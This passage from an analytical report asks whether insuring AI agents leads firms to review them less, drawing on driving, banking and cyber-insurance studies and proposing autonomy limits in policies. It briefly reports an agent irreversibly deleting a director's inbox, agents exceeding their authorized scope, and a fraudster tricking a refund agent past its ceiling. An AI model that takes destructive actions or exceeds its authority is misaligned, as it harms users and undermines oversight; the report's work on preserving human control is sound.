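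To estimate how belt use affects deaths, Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use that the laws brought about, an approach economists call *instrumental variables*. Simply comparing belt use with deaths would be misleading, because people may be more likely to wear belts where the roads are dangerous. The approach works if the laws affect deaths only by getting people to wear belts, and if states did not pass them in response to a change in deaths. Cohen and Einav argue that the timing depended mostly on politics, such as what else the governor wanted from the legislature that year.

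Their results show how easily a careless comparison can produce an apparent Peltzman effect. Across states, 10% more belt use was associated with about 1.6% more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. When they compared each state with itself over time, the same increase was associated with about 1.2% fewer of these deaths. When they used only the changes in belt use due to the laws, the estimate was 0.4% fewer, too small to distinguish from no effect. Deaths among car occupants fell by about 1.3%.

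The study doesn't rule out that belted drivers took somewhat more risks. Within its margin of error, 10% more belt use could have raised deaths outside cars by as much as 2%. But about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died each year, so even a 2% rise would have meant about 100 more deaths outside cars, compared with roughly 470 fewer inside them. The occupant figure already accounts for any crashes that careless belted drivers caused. A smaller check, on reported accidents in 17 states over six years, also found no clear effect.

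The finding that seat belt laws reduce occupant deaths has held up. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson et al., 2023) reproduced the original estimates and added 22 years of data. In the updated estimates, laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt are associated with 5–9% fewer occupant deaths, according to FORRT's replication database entry, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*.

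A belted driver still has good reasons to be careful, since a crash can injure him, wreck his car and land him in court. The retailer has fewer such reasons when an insurer pays for a bad refund. The seat belt result is therefore evidence that protection doesn't always cause an equal loss of care, but it is only weak evidence against the idea that insured deployers will check less.

### Compulsory insurance and road deaths

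Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied insurance itself in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most states began requiring drivers to carry insurance during this period, with 22 doing so by 1975 and 45 by 1997. A driver who buys a policy only because the law requires it has not chosen it because he expects to crash. Comparing states before and after the laws can therefore separate moral hazard from adverse selection, as long as nothing else about the laws changed how people drove.

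Many states adopted *no-fault* rules at the same time as compulsory insurance. Under these rules, drivers claim for their injuries on their own insurance and have less right to sue whoever caused the crash. To separate the effects of the two policies, Cohen and Dehejia first looked only at states and years without no-fault rules. There, compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. Using the compulsory insurance laws as an instrument, they estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raises traffic deaths by about 2%.

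If the laws insured another 2.4% of drivers, this estimate implies that they raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia estimated the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found no clear rise. The estimate was negative over the whole period and positive in the few years around each law's passage, but neither result was distinguishable from zero. They found a clear rise only when they allowed separately for how states enforced the laws. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law, which would hide some of the moral hazard among the newly insured. That is plausible, but it would mean that the laws changed driving in ways other than by insuring people, which the method assumes they did not. The figures for uninsured drivers also start only in 1976, so the estimates may not cover the same years.

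In the abstract of the journal version, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) still conclude that insurance leads to more deaths. It seems reasonable to treat this as real evidence of moral hazard, but not to rely on the 2% figure.

Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that no-fault rules increased deaths by about 6%, compared with compulsory insurance alone. No-fault reduces what drivers owe for the harm they cause, so it is more like a rule that makes deployers harder to sue than a policy that pays their losses. Among earlier studies of no-fault, one found more deaths, a reanalysis of it with more years of data found fewer, and others found no significant effect. None of them separated the effect of no-fault from that of the insurance requirements that came with it.

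States also set the minimum amount of insurance that drivers must carry. *On the Road Again*, which follows American states from 1982 to 2006, links increases in that minimum to higher death rates. Changing the minimum is closer to an underwriter's decision about how much of a loss to cover, but states that raise it may differ in other ways from those that don't.

Drivers who buy insurance because the law requires it most resemble deployers that buy it because a customer insists. Such a deployer may have gone without insurance until then because it had too little money to worry about being sued, or because it thought its agent was safe enough. A firm that buys a policy because it fears its agent's mistakes may respond quite differently, and these studies provide little evidence about such firms.

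### Employer-paid cover in Israel

*Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts* (Weisburd, 2012) studies whether people crash more when a crash costs them less. It uses data from a large Israeli company that gave free car insurance to employees whose jobs fell under a union's collective agreement, while those on individual contracts had to buy their own. Employees couldn't choose whether they got the benefit. The draft covers 5,472 policies from 2001 to 2008, held by 1,045 employees who all drove their own cars.

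After an accident, an employee with free cover paid only a deductible, which averaged $120. One with private cover paid a deductible of $160 and a higher premium at renewal. For someone paying a typical premium of $700, a first accident would have cost about $230, and a second one a year later about $370. Both groups had insurance, so the study measures the effect of making an accident cheaper, not the effect of being insured.

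The draft found that a $100 reduction in the cost of an accident raised the chance of having one by about 3.4 percentage points, from an average of 16.3% a year. The published version, *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts*, halves this to 1.7 points. It also raises the average saving from employer cover from about $115 to $235 per accident, so in both versions employees with free cover were about four points more likely to have an accident each year. The later figures suggest that an insurer setting a deductible would have to change it by twice as much to get the same change in driving.

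People who have less to pay after an accident may also be more likely to report it. To limit this effect, Weisburd counted only collisions between two or more cars, which are harder to leave unreported. Counting every reported accident raised the draft's estimate from 3.4 points to 5.5. An insurer that compares incident reports from insured and uninsured deployers will face the same problem, because a firm whose policy pays for investigations has more reason to find and record its agent's mistakes.

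Weisburd expected money to matter more in minor accidents, since fear of injury keeps drivers careful on the road whoever pays. The draft found a statistically clear effect on collisions in parking areas but not on larger ones. Its main estimate was higher for larger collisions, at 1.7 points compared with 0.9 for parking, but much less certain. A different calculation from the same model gave 1.6 points for parking and almost nothing for the road. The results are consistent with fear of injury limiting moral hazard, but they are far from proof.

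The employees also seem to have taken time to respond. Those with free cover had an accident rate of 9% in their first year with the insurer and 19% later, while the rate for those with private cover stayed at about 15%. Weisburd suggests that people were slow to understand how little an accident would cost them. In the draft, the estimated effect rose to 6.6 percentage points when Weisburd compared how the two groups' accident rates changed over time among 447 newly insured employees. This comparison removes any fixed difference between union jobs and others, but if drivers with free cover had an unusually safe first year for some other reason, the later rise would look like moral hazard when it was not.

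The study's main weakness is that the company did not assign cover at random. Employees on collective agreements differed from the others, and the study had no record of how far anyone drove. The comparison group had also chosen this insurer, while about half the employees without free cover had not. Still, of the driving studies, this one is closest to the case of a deployer with a flat premium, because someone else pays for the policy and an accident does not raise its price. It also involves ordinary financial losses that the policyholder can partly control. The main difference is that each driver made his own decisions and paid his own deductible, whereas an employee who approves refunds usually pays nothing when one goes wrong.

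Weisburd also describes a study closer to business, Schneider (2010), which found that moral hazard raised the accident rate among New York taxi drivers who leased their cabs by 16%, compared with those who owned them. When a leased cab loses value, much of the loss falls on its owner rather than the driver. Drivers choose whether to lease, however, so the estimate depends on how well Schneider accounted for differences between the two groups.

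### French contracts that charge more after each accident

An insurer might hope to keep a deployer careful by raising its premium after every loss. French car insurance has long worked this way. Weisburd explains that the insurer multiplies a driver's premium by 1.25 after an accident and by 0.95 after a year without one. Each accident therefore makes the next one more expensive. If the premium starts at 1,000, the first accident adds 250 and the second about 312.

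Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003) used this to look for moral hazard. If drivers respond to what an accident will cost them, each accident should make them more careful, and their chance of having another should fall. Adverse selection predicts no such fall, because a bad driver remains a bad driver. In a simple comparison between drivers, those who have had one accident will look more likely to have another, because more of them are bad drivers. Separating the two effects requires following the same people over time. The study did so and found no evidence of moral hazard.

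That result is weaker evidence against moral hazard than it might seem. A driver's second accident costs only about 62 more than the first, on a premium of 1,000, and drivers might ignore a difference that small but respond to a large one. Most were presumably also trying to avoid injury both before and after their first accident. Weisburd notes that later studies following Dutch and French drivers did find moral hazard.

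Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour (2010), in *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance*, extended the French method and applied it to data from 1995 to 1997. They allowed for drivers learning over time, which earlier tests could have mistaken for a response to price. They found moral hazard among drivers with less than 15 years' experience, along with learning among those with less than five, and neither among drivers with more than 15.

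The same confusion would arise at the retailer. Suppose its agent pays a fraudster, the retailer's insurer raises the premium, and the head of customer service doubles the number of spot checks. The higher premium may have persuaded her, or she may have learned that fraudsters can fool the agent. A firm with no insurance might have done the same. Judging by the French record, charging by past losses can encourage care among some customers, but a modest increase may do little. Incidents may also be so rare that the agent, or the model behind it, changes before the deployer learns much from its premiums.

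### Banks and company directors

A firm sets the limit on an AI agent's authority deliberately, usually in a meeting. Decisions by banks and company boards resemble this more closely than driving does, because driving is mostly habit. It is fairly clear from who receives the money how insurance could affect those decisions, but we can't tell from this how large the effects are.

Deposit insurance protects a bank's customers. If an uninsured bank makes reckless loans, its depositors have reason to withdraw their money or demand more interest, and fear of this may restrain the bank. Insured depositors needn't worry, so the bank can take more risk without losing them. Here insurance removes someone else's reason to watch the bank, unlike a policy that reimburses the retailer for bad refunds. Similarly, a hotel chain that asks how the retailer's staff supervise its AI agent might stop asking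 once the retailer shows a certificate of insurance. The retailer would then face less outside pressure to check the agent, even if its own share of every loss stayed the same.

Comparing insured banks with uninsured ones does not by itself reveal moral hazard, because shaky banks have the most to gain from joining a voluntary scheme. A law that requires one class of banks to join and excludes another removes that choice, much as compulsory insurance does for drivers. The comparison is still imperfect, because depositors may move from uninsured banks to insured ones and change how both groups behave. Comparisons of AI deployers could have the same problem if customers preferred suppliers with AI cover.

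Directors' and officers' insurance pays for claims against the people who run a company. Suppose a study found that companies with more of this cover made worse acquisitions. The cover might have made directors less worried about shareholder lawsuits, or boards already planning risky takeovers might have bought more cover.

Giving an AI agent more authority is more like approving a takeover than like driving, because a few people decide and others bear much of any loss. But directors' insurance protects the people who decide, while a policy for AI agents usually protects the company. A manager may still lose her job if the agent issues a batch of wrong refunds. Evidence about directors' insurance would therefore apply best to a small firm whose owner sets the limits on the agent's authority, because there the policy protects the person who decides.

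### Cyber insurance and security effort

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to insurance for AI agents. The same firms buy both, often from the same insurers, and losses depend on controls inside the firm's own systems. In Zhang and Zhu's model, where the insurer can't see a firm's security, insurance may weaken that security but never improves it. But real insurers can ask for particular controls before covering a firm, which could leave the firm safer than it was without insurance.

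These two effects are easy to confuse in a survey. Suppose an insurer accepts only retailers that check at least one refund in five, and each of them cuts this to one in eight after buying the policy. If uninsured retailers check one in ten, a survey would show that insured retailers check more, even though insurance made them all check less. The same mistake is possible with security, because an insurer that turns away careless applicants will have customers who look careful even if cover makes them less careful than they were.

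Insurance also deserves credit for checks that firms add to qualify for it. Suppose a retailer that checked no refunds starts checking one in five to get the policy, then drops to one in eight once it is insured. It still checks more than it did originally. A study that began on the day the policy took effect would capture only the decline, so a researcher would have to start before the firm applied to measure the full effect.

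Trout says that people on both sides of the wider debate over whether insurers make their customers safer, including himself, have mostly collected examples. Supporters cite insurers that audited their customers, enforced safety codes or paid for safety research. Sceptics cite insurers that underpriced risk to win business, failed to coordinate with each other, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Neither side disputes that insurers sometimes reduce harm overall, but how often and when they do so is much less clear from lists of cases, because people tend to write about the striking ones.

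*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that Trout cites, draws its lessons from cybersecurity. Even a precise estimate from cyber insurance might not hold for agents. A firm that weakens its security usually saves only the cost of the controls. A firm that gives an agent more authority also gets more work done, so it may have a stronger reason to relax its controls. But an insurer can see a spending limit more easily than most of what keeps a network secure.

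### How an AI deployer compares

Across the studies, insurance appears to have a larger effect when people bear the financial cost themselves, when a mistake can't injure them, and when carelessness doesn't raise their premium. None of the studies varied these conditions one at a time, so they support at most a judgment about direction. The percentages don't carry over to AI agents. A four-point rise in Israeli car accidents reflects a particular deductible, a particular penalty and how people drive, so it can't be used to estimate how many refunds a retailer would stop checking.

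An AI deployer's position also varies between firms. A shop owner who approves refunds herself is in much the same position as an Israeli driver, but a manager in a large company may not be. Who gets hurt also depends on the agent's job. A bad refund costs money, but an agent that controls industrial equipment might injure the firm's own workers, which gives managers a reason to be careful whatever the firm's insurance covers.

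Car insurers have traditionally known little about how carefully their customers drive, except where a device in the car records it. The insurer of a firm that deploys an AI agent could know more about its customer's behavior, at least about how much authority the firm gives the agent.

The table scores the deployer on each feature. "Larger" means the feature would probably make insurance reduce care more, and "smaller" means it would probably make insurance reduce care less.

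| Feature | What other fields suggest | The AI deployer | Likely effect of cover on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Weisburd's drivers chose their own level of care and paid their own deductibles | An owner may do both, but in a large firm different people decide and pay | Larger in small firms, smaller in large ones |
| Who is hurt | The Israeli evidence hints at a stronger response where only money is at stake | Bad refunds hurt nobody physically, though other agents' mistakes can | Larger for financial errors, smaller where staff could be injured |
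| Whether care is visible | Insurers usually can't see how carefully people drive | Spending limits and approvals leave records, but attention does not | Smaller for authority if the insurer uses the records, larger for the quality of review |
| How price responds | Israeli drivers with no penalty at renewal had more accidents, while French tests of rising premiums gave mixed results | Depends on the policy | Larger with a flat premium, smaller with one that tracks authority and review |
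| Experience | Dionne and colleagues found moral hazard only among drivers with less than 15 years' experience | Firms have had little time to learn how agents fail | Possibly larger, though learning could make firms more careful whether or not they have cover |

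## Testing whether insured deployers delegate more

Evidence from drivers and banks suggests which deployers might become less careful once insured, but only deployers' own records can show whether they do. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have compared how much the same firms delegated to AI agents before and after gaining or losing cover. An insurer or large broker may have done so privately, since it knows when its customers' policies began.

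Research on insuring agents has focused on the problems insurers face. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing cover using records of what an agent did on each task, and calling in a person only when the expected loss justifies the cost. An insurer could use this approach to set premiums, but not to predict how customers will behave once they are insured.

### Two surveys about fear and demand

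The best-known figures on the subject appear in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), which reports that about 60% of business leaders have slowed their use of AI for fear of errors, and that it is "no coincidence" that over 90% want insurance for it. The two figures come from different surveys of different people, and neither shows what a firm does after it buys a policy. They suggest, but don't establish, that firms are restricting their agents for lack of cover and would give them more authority once insured.

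The 60% comes from a survey by the consultancy BCG and is a share of chief executives, not of business leaders in general (Apotheker, 2026, *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*). According to BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), the survey covered 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives. Most worked for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. BCG's slides print the wording of many questions but not of this one, so a chief executive who "slowed implementation" may have postponed an agent's launch, kept its spending limit low, or had staff check more of its work. The figure also doesn't show whether insurance would have changed these decisions. About 90% of the chief executives expected agents to produce measurable returns in 2026, so many probably planned to delegate more with or without insurance.

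The 90% comes from *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are chief executives of insurance companies. In February 2025, the association surveyed 600 people online who make or influence their organization's insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. Their organizations all used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years, so the sample left out firms that avoid the technology and firms without insurance.

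Survey respondents answered the question "What Gen-AI-related risks do you want covered by your insurance?" by choosing from a list that included cybersecurity, liability and reputational risks. The 90% figure seems to count everyone who chose at least one, and they did not have to pay for the cover they chose. More than two thirds also said they would pay at least 10% more for such cover, but Jia and colleagues call this surprisingly high and advise caution. The questions were about generative AI, not agents, and its most common use was writing internal reports and summaries.

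Trout and three of his co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the brokers Aon and Tysers. All of these companies stand to gain if more firms buy AI cover. The figures would be weak evidence about delegation even if a neutral party had gathered them. Two retailers could both say in a survey that they want insurance, one to cover its existing agent without changing anything and the other so that it can raise its agent's ceiling to $5,000.

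Trout and colleagues expect insurance to lead firms to use agents more, and they welcome this. They cite an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that about $200 billion of American economic output over a decade depends on insurers' involvement. The company produced this estimate by changing the US readiness score in an International Monetary Fund forecast and scaling the result. The estimate therefore assumes that better insurance increases adoption, so it isn't evidence that it does.

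The Geneva Association's survey is more useful for identifying problems in designing a test. Firms that used generative AI more often, or had suffered severe failures, showed more demand for cover, which Jia and colleagues read as a possible sign of adverse selection. More than 60% of medium and large firms believed that their existing insurance already covered these risks. A researcher who classed every firm without an AI insurance policy as uninsured would misclassify many of them, because they may already behave as though an insurer will pay.

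### Delegation grows without insurance

Suppose the retailer buys a policy six months after it starts using its refund agent, and by the end of the year its staff check one small refund in ten instead of one in five. The policy may have caused the drop, but firms and individuals also check agents less as they get used to them.

The best data come from Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users more often let it run without approving any of its actions. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default, so some may just have taken time to switch to the setting they preferred. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have partly replaced approving actions in advance with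 watching the agent and stepping in, so counting only approvals would exaggerate how much oversight they gave up.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of the same study, reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that the trend came partly from users growing to trust the models they had, and not only from better models.

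A vendor can change how much its customers review by changing a default. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", which lets Claude Code proceed without most requests for approval, the default on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of requests, which suggests habit, although most of the requests were probably for safe commands. It also reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but if it is right, some firms that cut human review are no less careful than before. The new default applied to the Team plan but not to enterprise customers. If most of the insured firms in a study were on the Team plan and most of the others were not, insurance would appear to have caused a drop in review that was due to the new default.

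Deployers may also delegate more because experts advise it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proven reliable, so a firm that follows this advice will review less as its agent's record grows. Review can also get worse unintentionally. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, argues that long use of AI erodes the abilities people need to oversee it. If so, the retailer's reviewers will catch fewer bad refunds each year whether or not the retailer has insurance.

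A test therefore has to compare changes over time in two groups of firms. Suppose firms that buy cover reduce the share of actions they review from 28% to 19%, while similar firms without cover reduce it from 30% to 26%. The insured firms' fall of 9 points would overstate the effect of insurance, because 4 of those points would probably have happened anyway. The gap of 7 points between the final figures would also overstate it, because 2 of those points existed before anyone bought a policy. Subtracting the uninsured firms' fall from the insured firms' fall gives 5 points. Economists call this a *difference-in-differences* estimate, and it is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without insurance.

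### What to record

The main outcome should be the share of the agent's actions that a person reviews before they take effect. To measure authority, the researcher also needs to record the largest sum the agent can commit without a person's approval and what else it may do alone, such as deleting records or emailing customers.

The share of actions reviewed can change even when the firm's rules don't. If the retailer receives many small refund requests in December, its staff will see a smaller share of all requests. To avoid this problem, the researcher can apply each later month's rules to the same typical set of refunds from before the policy and calculate the share that would go to staff. Staff saw 280 of the retailer's original 1,000 weekly refunds, or 28%. Raising the agent's ceiling from $100 to $500 would lower this share by 6.4 points, and cutting spot checks from one in five to one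 in twenty would lower it by 13.5 points.

The researcher should record the largest sum an agent can commit without review in a day as well as in one payment, because an agent with a $500 ceiling may be able to pay the same customer ten times. Permissions are harder to add up, since reading an order and deleting a customer's account both count as one. It makes sense to group them by how much harm a mistake could do and whether staff could reverse it, and to count new permissions only in the higher-risk groups.

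The logs should also record which model the agent used, what the vendor's default settings were, and whether a person or a program made each check. Measuring how carefully staff made their checks requires separate tests. Twice a year, the researcher should ask the people who set the agent's limits what they think their insurance covers and how often they think the agent makes mistakes.

Logging has to begin before a firm applies for insurance, because the firm may tighten its controls to qualify. Armilla, for example, tests a customer's AI models for vulnerabilities before agreeing to cover them and assesses how the customer manages risk, according to Newsmax.

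### Which firms to compare

Insurers are adding AI exclusions to existing policies, which makes it possible to test whether insured firms delegate more. Suppose an insurer adds an "absolute" exclusion to every errors-and-omissions policy as it comes up for renewal. Firms that renew in January then lose their cover for AI six months before firms that renew in July. A firm's renewal month often depends on when it first bought insurance, perhaps years before it had an AI agent, so it should have little to do with the firm's plans for the agent. If cover makes firms less careful, those that lost it in January should start reviewing more of their agents' work than those that are still covered.

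This test works only if the old policy might have paid for the agent's mistakes. We would learn nothing about refunds from an exclusion in the retailer's general liability policy, because that policy never covered them. An accounting firm whose agent answers clients' tax questions would be a better subject, as long as its managers know about the exclusion. Some firms will buy replacement cover, but they should stay in the January group because removing them would leave a group of firms that cared less about insurance.

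If an insurer starts selling a new policy in some states before others, a researcher could compare how much firms in each group delegate to AI agents. But most firms may not buy the policy, and those that do may already have been planning to delegate more.

A better approach is for the insurer to take applications as usual and then choose by lottery which approved applicants start immediately and which wait a year. Everyone in the study would then have wanted the policy and qualified for it. Insurers might agree to this for a new product if they lacked the capacity to cover everyone at once. Cowbell's policy for AI agents goes on sale in January 2027, which leaves about three months to arrange a study and start logging.

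Waiting for insurance can change what firms do. A retailer that expects cover next January may put off raising its agent's ceiling until then, which would make the effect of insurance look larger than it is. A short wait would reduce this problem but might end before insured firms have responded. In Weisburd's study of Israeli drivers, employees with free cover had more accidents only after their first year. Deployers can change an agent's settings much faster than drivers change their habits, but finding no effect after six months would still be weak evidence that insurance has none.

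### How many firms a test needs

Suppose the researcher wants to be able to detect a difference of 5 points between the two groups in how much the share of actions reviewed changes. Firms will vary a lot for their own reasons, so assume that these changes have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group. The number of firms needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 5²

which comes to about 250, or 500 firms in all. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if insurance has no effect. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, which statisticians call 80% *power*.

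With 250 firms in each group, the measured difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.8 points. It has to be nearly twice that, about 3.5 points, before we can be reasonably confident that it isn't due to chance. If the true difference is 5 points, the measured difference would exceed 3.5 points in about four out of five studies of this size.

| True difference | Standard deviation across firms | Firms needed per group |
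|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 points | about 63 |
| 5 points | 20 points | about 250 |
| 5 points | 30 points | about 565 |
| 2.5 points | 20 points | about 1,000 |

The standard deviation of 20 points is a guess, so the researcher should first run a pilot with a few dozen firms. Recording more actions at each firm doesn't make up for too few firms, because a single manager's decision may change how staff treat thousands of refunds. The study would also need more firms if many of them shared a vendor and changed their settings together. If a fifth of the firms were likely to drop out, the researcher should recruit about 315 per group.

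The lottery should include only approved applicants, because firms that don't buy the policy would dilute the measured effect. If the researcher compared whole states and half the firms bought the policy where it was available, a 5-point effect on buyers would shrink to 2.5 points across all firms, and the study would need about 1,000 firms on each side. If one firm in ten bought it, the study would need about 25,000 on each side. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 firms, but persuading 500 to share their agents' logs for a year would be much harder and would probably require an insurer's help.

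### Which results would count

The researcher should choose the main outcome before seeing any data. If insurance had no effect and the study tested three unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one would appear to show an effect is about 14%. The natural choice is the share of actions reviewed, with authority reported alongside it. But at firms that already review almost nothing, only authority can show a change.

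The hypothesis would gain strong support if review fell at least 3.5 points further at insured firms than at the others, after following the same trend in both groups until cover began. If the gap opened before firms applied for cover, something other than the policy probably caused it. The case would be stronger still if a separate study found that firms reviewed more after an exclusion removed their cover.

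A small average effect can hide large changes at a few firms. The retailer example gives a reason to expect this, because cover changes the decision only where review was barely worthwhile without it. If three insured firms in eight cut their spot-check rate from 20% to 5% and the rest did nothing, the average fall would be about 6 percentage points. The researcher should also report how many firms made large cuts.

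If the study found no difference, that would be evidence against a 5-point fall in review, but the study could easily miss a 2-point fall. An estimated fall of 2 points would be largely inconclusive, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight increase in review to a fall of more than 5 points. If insured firms reviewed more than the others, the insurer's conditions probably encouraged care more than its payments discouraged it.

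To judge whether the extra delegation was harmful, the researcher would also have to compare what firms saved on review with what they and others lost from the agents' mistakes. Insured firms may report more of their losses than uninsured firms do, so outside reviewers should examine a random sample of unreviewed actions from both groups.

### Why insured firms changed

If insured firms do delegate more, an underwriter will want to know whether the cause is loss shifting, reassurance or access. Each should produce a different pattern in the logs and in managers' answers.

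| Route | When delegation should rise | Where it should rise | What managers should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss shifting | When cover begins | Actions whose losses the policy pays | No change in how often they think the agent fails |
| Reassurance | When the insurer approves the firm, perhaps before cover begins | Any of the agent's work, covered or not | A belief that the agent fails less often than they used to think |
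| Access | When a customer or the board accepts the policy | New systems and customers, with existing work unchanged | A requirement to have insurance |

The lottery helps to separate these explanations. Firms on the waiting list have the insurer's approval but not its promise to pay, so any reassurance from approval should affect insured and waitlisted firms about equally. Any difference between them should come mostly from loss shifting or access, and the dates when customers gave the agent access would help to tell those two apart. To measure reassurance, the researcher would also need a group of similar firms that had never applied. That comparison would be imperfect, because an insurer's tests may also reveal real faults or give managers good grounds for confidence.

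Exclusions offer another way to detect reassurance. Suppose an accounting firm's insurer excludes AI from its errors-and-omissions policy, and the firm responds by checking both its agent's advice to clients and its internal bookkeeping more closely. The policy never paid for bookkeeping mistakes, so the firm has no more to lose from them than before. Its managers more likely took the exclusion as a warning about the agent.

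## Writing limits on agent autonomy into a policy

An insurer that starts covering AI agents in 2027 will have to choose its terms before anyone could finish such a study. If it worries that customers will delegate more once insured, it can write in an *autonomy limit*, a term that ties cover to a ceiling on the agent's authority or to a minimum of human review. Zhu warns that insured firms may deploy and monitor their agents differently, and offers sample clauses that would keep an agent close to what the insurer agreed to. No public claims data show how well such clauses work, so the argument for them relies on incentives and on the law governing similar terms in other policies.

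The insurer and the deployer can draw up a limit in four steps:

1. List everything the agent may do.
2. Sort those actions by how easily staff can reverse them, how much money they involve and whether they affect outsiders.
3. Set a rule for human review of each group of actions.
4. Decide what happens to the cover if the deployer breaks each rule.

### Zhu's scale of autonomy

Zhu places AI systems on a scale with five levels:

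- *Assistive systems*, such as chatbots and coding assistants, produce text or code but can't act beyond the conversation.
- *Tool-enabled copilots* can look things up and prepare actions, but a person approves anything important.
- *Autonomous digital agents* carry out transactions, change files and contact outsiders themselves.
- *Multi-agent systems* consist of several agents that divide up a job and delegate parts of it to each other.
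- *Cyber-physical agents* control physical things, such as robots, vehicles, medical devices or energy systems.

Zhu calls an agent's degree of autonomy a "first-order rating variable", one of the main facts an insurer should use to set the premium, because it affects how often claims arise and how large they are. If an agent only writes drafts, a person can correct a mistake before anyone loses money, but an agent that makes payments can lose the money directly. An insurer that sets premiums mainly by revenue would miss this difference between two retailers of the same size if one used its agent for drafts and the other for payments.

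A system's place on the scale depends on whether it can change things outside itself. A model that scores job applicants is agentic in Zhu's sense only if it also acts on the scores, for example by sending rejections.

### Why one level per firm is too coarse

The refund agent operates at three levels. It is an assistive system when it drafts a reply to a customer, a copilot when it prepares a $300 refund for staff to approve, and an autonomous agent when it pays $60 by itself. If the insurer rated the whole firm by the highest level, the retailer could not improve its rating by sending more refunds to staff for approval, because the agent would stay on the third level as long as it could pay anything alone. If the insurer rated the firm by what the agent does most often, which may well be drafting, it would overlook the payments.

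The levels are also very wide. The retailer could raise its agent's ceiling from $100 to $5,000, or cut its spot checks from one in five to one in twenty, and the agent would still be on the third level. Insurance might encourage such changes, and a policy that only named a level would not prevent them.

Some insurers are beginning to use only two categories, supervised AI and systems that run with little or no human intervention, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes commentary by law firms and other advisers. The refund agent falls into either category, depending on the size of the refund. The article's suggested questions for customers are more useful than the two categories, because they cover what stops an agent from reaching other systems and which actions the firm has expressly forbidden.

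### Listing and sorting the agent's actions

The list should come from the agent's actual permissions, which may go well beyond what its job requires. Someone who sets up the refund agent in a hurry may give it an employee's login, which also lets it change customers' bank details and delete their accounts. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend *least privilege*, giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The retailer loses nothing by removing permissions its agent never uses, so this is probably the cheapest limit an insurer can ask for.

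Some of the remaining actions are easy to undo. Staff can throw away a bad draft, but they may never recover a deleted file. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent that immediately and irreversibly deleted the inbox of a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Reversibility also depends on what the deployer has prepared. A nightly backup makes most deletions reversible, and the retailer's one-hour queue lets staff stop a small refund before it is paid. A deployer can therefore qualify for lighter review by making mistakes easier to undo. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe a Google Cloud proposal to bundle an agent's actions so that staff can reverse them together.

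Sorting actions by monetary value alone would put some dangerous ones in too lenient a group. An email costs nothing to send, but nobody can take it back, and if it contains another customer's address, that customer may sue. It makes sense to put each action in the strictest group that its reversibility, value or effect on outsiders would justify.

### Setting the review rules

For each group, the policy can forbid the action, require a person to approve it every time, require spot checks, or let the agent act without review. Bengio and colleagues found similar tiers in products on sale. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Singapore's government framework for AI agents also recommends human approval for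 unusual behavior. A fixed ceiling would miss some unusual behavior, such as the refund agent paying ten times its usual number of $90 refunds one evening.

An insurer that requires human approval for everything an agent does risks causing *approval fatigue*, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without scrutiny. Perplexity and Anthropic both warn of this in submissions that Bengio and colleagues cite. If the policy made staff approve every $5 refund, they might only glance at the $5,000 ones.

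At the error rate assumed for the hotel refunds, checking a $100 refund costs $2 and saves about 4 cents on average, so spot checks on small refunds are useful mainly because they can reveal a fault that affects many refunds. Suppose an update causes the agent to get one small refund in ten wrong. The retailer handles about 129 small refunds a day. If its staff check one in five, they see about 26 and have about an 87% chance of catching at least one bad refund on the first day. If they check one in twenty, they see only six or seven, and the chance is about 39%. The insurer should therefore set the checking rate according to how quickly it wants the retailer to notice a new fault.

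### When the agent breaks the limit and when the firm does

An agent might wrongly pay a customer $900 because it exceeded its authority or because the firm gave it more authority. The insurer should treat these two losses differently.

According to Insurance Journal, Cowbell's policy applies when an "AI Incident" occurs, which includes an AI tool exceeding its authorized scope, acting without required approval or failing to operate within established controls. If a fraudster tricks the refund agent into paying $900 despite its $100 ceiling, the retailer has suffered the kind of accident it bought insurance for. An autonomy limit that excluded such losses would make the policy nearly useless.

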